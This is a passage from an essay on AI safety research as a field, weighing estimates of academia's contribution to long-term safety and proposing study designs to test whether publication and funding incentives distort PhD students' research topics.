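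Even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how many papers each area should have. Respondents judged what extra money would achieve, and an area with few papers may score well because nobody has yet done the easy work. If a thousand students moved into evaluations of biological risks, the next one would probably add little. Such work may also be rare because it requires expertise in biology or access that machine learning students lack.

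Experts' opinions had also changed, or at least differed between samples. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, testing models from the outside, and governance research. A student who began an interpretability project in 2023 and published it in 2025 was following the advice of the time. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety and seniority, and neither the interviewer nor O'Brien and colleagues claimed that their samples represented the field.

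People who define safety differently would find other gaps. Silva reports that only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, and that 8 of the 2,182 mention race. Someone who thinks discrimination is a central safety problem could look at the same conferences and conclude that more students should work on it, but all six areas on fairness in the expert survey had too few ratings to rank.

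### An estimate of what universities contribute

These comparisons leave out researchers who help with safety while working on something else. In 2020, Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to include them in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He used "long-term safety" to mean research that helps people control AI at least as capable as humans. He argued that academics who make today's systems more robust or easier to understand contribute to it even if they never think about advanced AI.

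Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then calculated the share of their work that is relevant to long-term safety as

*SR* = (*C* × *CS* × *SL*) + (*S* × *SL*).

*C* is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and *S* is the share on short-term safety. *CS* is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety, and *SL* is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps in the long term. Multiplying *SR* by the number of researchers gives the size of the relevant workforce. Because these people aren't aiming at the long-term problem, he assumed that their work is worth 80% less per unit than dedicated work.

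He compared the result with the contribution of people who deliberately worked on long-term safety, most of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One review he cited covered about 110 AI researchers who had published such work in 2019. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order of magnitude, but wrote that he had little confidence in the exact numbers.

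An example with invented inputs shows how much the estimate depends on the two overlaps. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, *C* is 80% and *S* is 2%. If *CS* is 5% and *SL* is 10%, then *SR* is 0.6%, which gives 540 relevant researchers. After the 80% discount, they count as 108 dedicated researchers, almost exactly the number the review covered. The table varies only the overlaps.

| | *SL* = 1% | *SL* = 10% | *SL* = 50% |
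|---|---|---|---|
| *CS* = 1% | 5 | 50 | 252 |
| *CS* = 5% | 11 | 108 | 540 |
| *CS* = 20% | 32 | 324 | 1,620 |

Estimates of academia's contribution range from about one-twentieth of the dedicated researchers' contribution to about fifteen times as much. Both overlaps are guesses, and *SL* matters most because it multiplies everything. People who expect advanced AI to resemble today's systems will choose a higher *SL* than those who expect a fundamentally new design. Better counts of academics would hardly narrow the range.

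A commenter, Buck, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but thought it more likely that the discount should be much larger. He estimated that dedicated safety researchers did roughly 70% of the work, weighted by value. He thought alignment needs focused attention, so people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems.

If 110 dedicated researchers produce 70% of the value, Buck's figure, then everyone else produces as much as 47 of them (110 × 30/70). Divided among 540 relevant academics, that is about 9% of a dedicated researcher's output each, a discount of 91%. If *SL* were 50%, there would be 2,700 relevant academics and the discount would be 98%. Buck's 70% is therefore consistent both with few academics doing relevant work and with many doing work of little value.

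Buck's figures divide value between people who aim at long-term safety and people who don't, and a PhD student can be in either group. The figures therefore don't estimate the value produced outside universities. Leech counted dedicated safety researchers separately, wherever they worked, and thought perhaps a third of their work took place at universities. If that third was as valuable as the rest, then on Buck's figures universities produced more than half of the total value, about 23% through dedicated research and another 30% through everyone else.

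A participant in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study of safety and ethics researchers, suspected that the safety community was somewhat prejudiced on this point. The participant said its members think much of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia. There was some evidence for Buck's side of the argument, though. Leech listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, then named two from safety organisations in the previous year or so that he thought were more significant. He replied that the nine were only examples he had happened to notice.

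The overlap, *SL*, also affects how much safety value is lost when an individual student gives up a preferred safety project for a more publishable one on current models. The loss is small if *SL* is high and nearly total if it is close to zero.

### Why a gap in topics isn't distortion

The counts and surveys above don't measure how academic incentives affect what AI safety PhD students work on. They cover finished papers and experts' opinions, but not what the same students would have worked on without those incentives.

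Nonprofits and PhD programs can differ in the topics they work on simply because different people join them. Suppose that 40% of the people who join nonprofits and 10% of those who start PhDs already want to work on control, and that nobody ever changes topic. Control's share of effort will be 30 percentage points higher at the nonprofits, although neither institution has influenced anyone. Selection can also hide an institution's effect. If PhD students were more interested in control at the start and the degree made them less interested, the two groups could end up working on it equally often.

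Researchers inside and outside universities also differ in their computing power and in what companies let them examine. A fair comparison would match them on both, but most papers don't even state the number of GPUs.

Employers also differ in which work they leave out of the published record. Suppose evaluations of dangerous capabilities make up 20% of the projects at both a university and a nonprofit. The university turns 80% of all its projects into conference papers. The nonprofit does the same with its other projects but turns only 20% of its evaluations into conference papers, because it gives the rest to companies or posts them on its website. Evaluations will then make up 20% of the university's conference papers and about 6% of the nonprofit's. Anyone who compared only these papers would wrongly conclude that the nonprofit neglected evaluations.

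Companies also withhold research, and they withhold more on some topics than others. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while details of some defences could help attackers. Conference counts also omit rejected papers. If students often write about control but reviewers reject their papers, the record will contain little control research even though the students never changed their agendas.

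### Following people before and after the PhD

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid much of the selection problem. Publication databases such as OpenAlex, which Strauss and colleagues used, record authors' affiliations on each paper, so a research team could trace what graduates worked on before and after they left university. The team would also have to collect forum posts and reports, or it would mistake a change in where people publish for a change in what they study.

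Topics also change as people get older and the field moves on, so graduates who stay in academia can serve as a comparison. Suppose control accounts for 5% of everyone's work during the PhD, then rises to 25% among graduates who join nonprofits and 12% among equally experienced graduates who stay in universities. The first group's rise exceeds the second's by 13 percentage points, which is a better estimate of the effect of leaving than the full 20-point rise.

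Those 13 points could still arise because a nonprofit director assigns the topics, or because some graduates left to work on control, which already interested them. Evidence for distortion would be stronger if graduates moved to the problems they had privately ranked highest as students, with no more computing power than before. If they kept their old agendas once papers mattered less, that would be weak evidence against distortion, since their beliefs may have shifted to fit their work.

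A change during the PhD would be easier to interpret. When reviewers accept the last paper that a department requires, the student has met the requirement but keeps the same supervisor and equipment. ICLR makes many rejected papers and their scores public, so researchers could compare students whose last required paper was narrowly accepted with students whose paper was narrowly rejected. If the successful students then started longer and riskier projects, the requirement had probably been holding them back. If both groups carried on as before, the requirement probably had little effect on their topics, though the successful students might still be cautious because they want academic jobs.

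### Fellowship cut-offs

Applicants just above and just below a fellowship's cut-off are likely to be similar, so a sudden difference in their later research topics would probably be due to the award. This comparison needs the selectors' scores for winners and losers, which funders hold but rarely publish. The US National Science Foundation names the winners of its graduate fellowship and the applicants who receive an honourable mention, which allows a rough comparison, but without scores nobody can tell who was close to the cut-off.

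A study comparing fellows with runners-up must use a fellowship that leaves students free to choose their topics. The Buterin fellowship requires work on existential safety, so a difference between the two groups might only show that fellows followed its terms. It is also too small, with 15 listed recipients. If 50% of fellows and 30% of runners-up chose a risky agenda, a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

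If a large, unrestricted fellowship led students to take up the problems they had described as most valuable when they applied, that would be evidence that the terms of professors' grants had been distorting agendas, provided the award didn't also pay for better equipment. If fellows and runners-up chose the same topics, grants would look less important. Publication pressure could still matter a great deal, because both groups apply for the same jobs afterwards.

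### When a supervisor leaves

When a supervisor leaves for a company, the student gets a different adviser without having chosen the change, much like students whose teachers were expelled after the English Civil War. Researchers could identify many of these departures from the affiliations on papers and use departmental web pages to help match students with supervisors. They would still need the students' application essays or an early survey to learn what the students had wanted to study.

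Which topics students switch to would matter more than whether they switch. If they returned to the problems in their applications, the old supervisor had probably been steering them away. If they adopted the new supervisor's topics, this would show that supervisors influence agendas, but not whether the influence was good for safety. Students who kept their topics might have chosen them freely, or might have been too close to graduating to start again. Students in their first two years would therefore provide the clearest evidence.

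The comparison group would be students in the same department and year whose supervisors stayed. Even then, students whose supervisors leave may also lose funding and equipment. A supervisor who moves to a company may also make it easier for students to get jobs there, which gives them a new incentive at the same time as the old one disappears. Researchers could reduce these problems by studying departments that guaranteed students' funding and equipment when a supervisor left, though that would leave fewer students to study.
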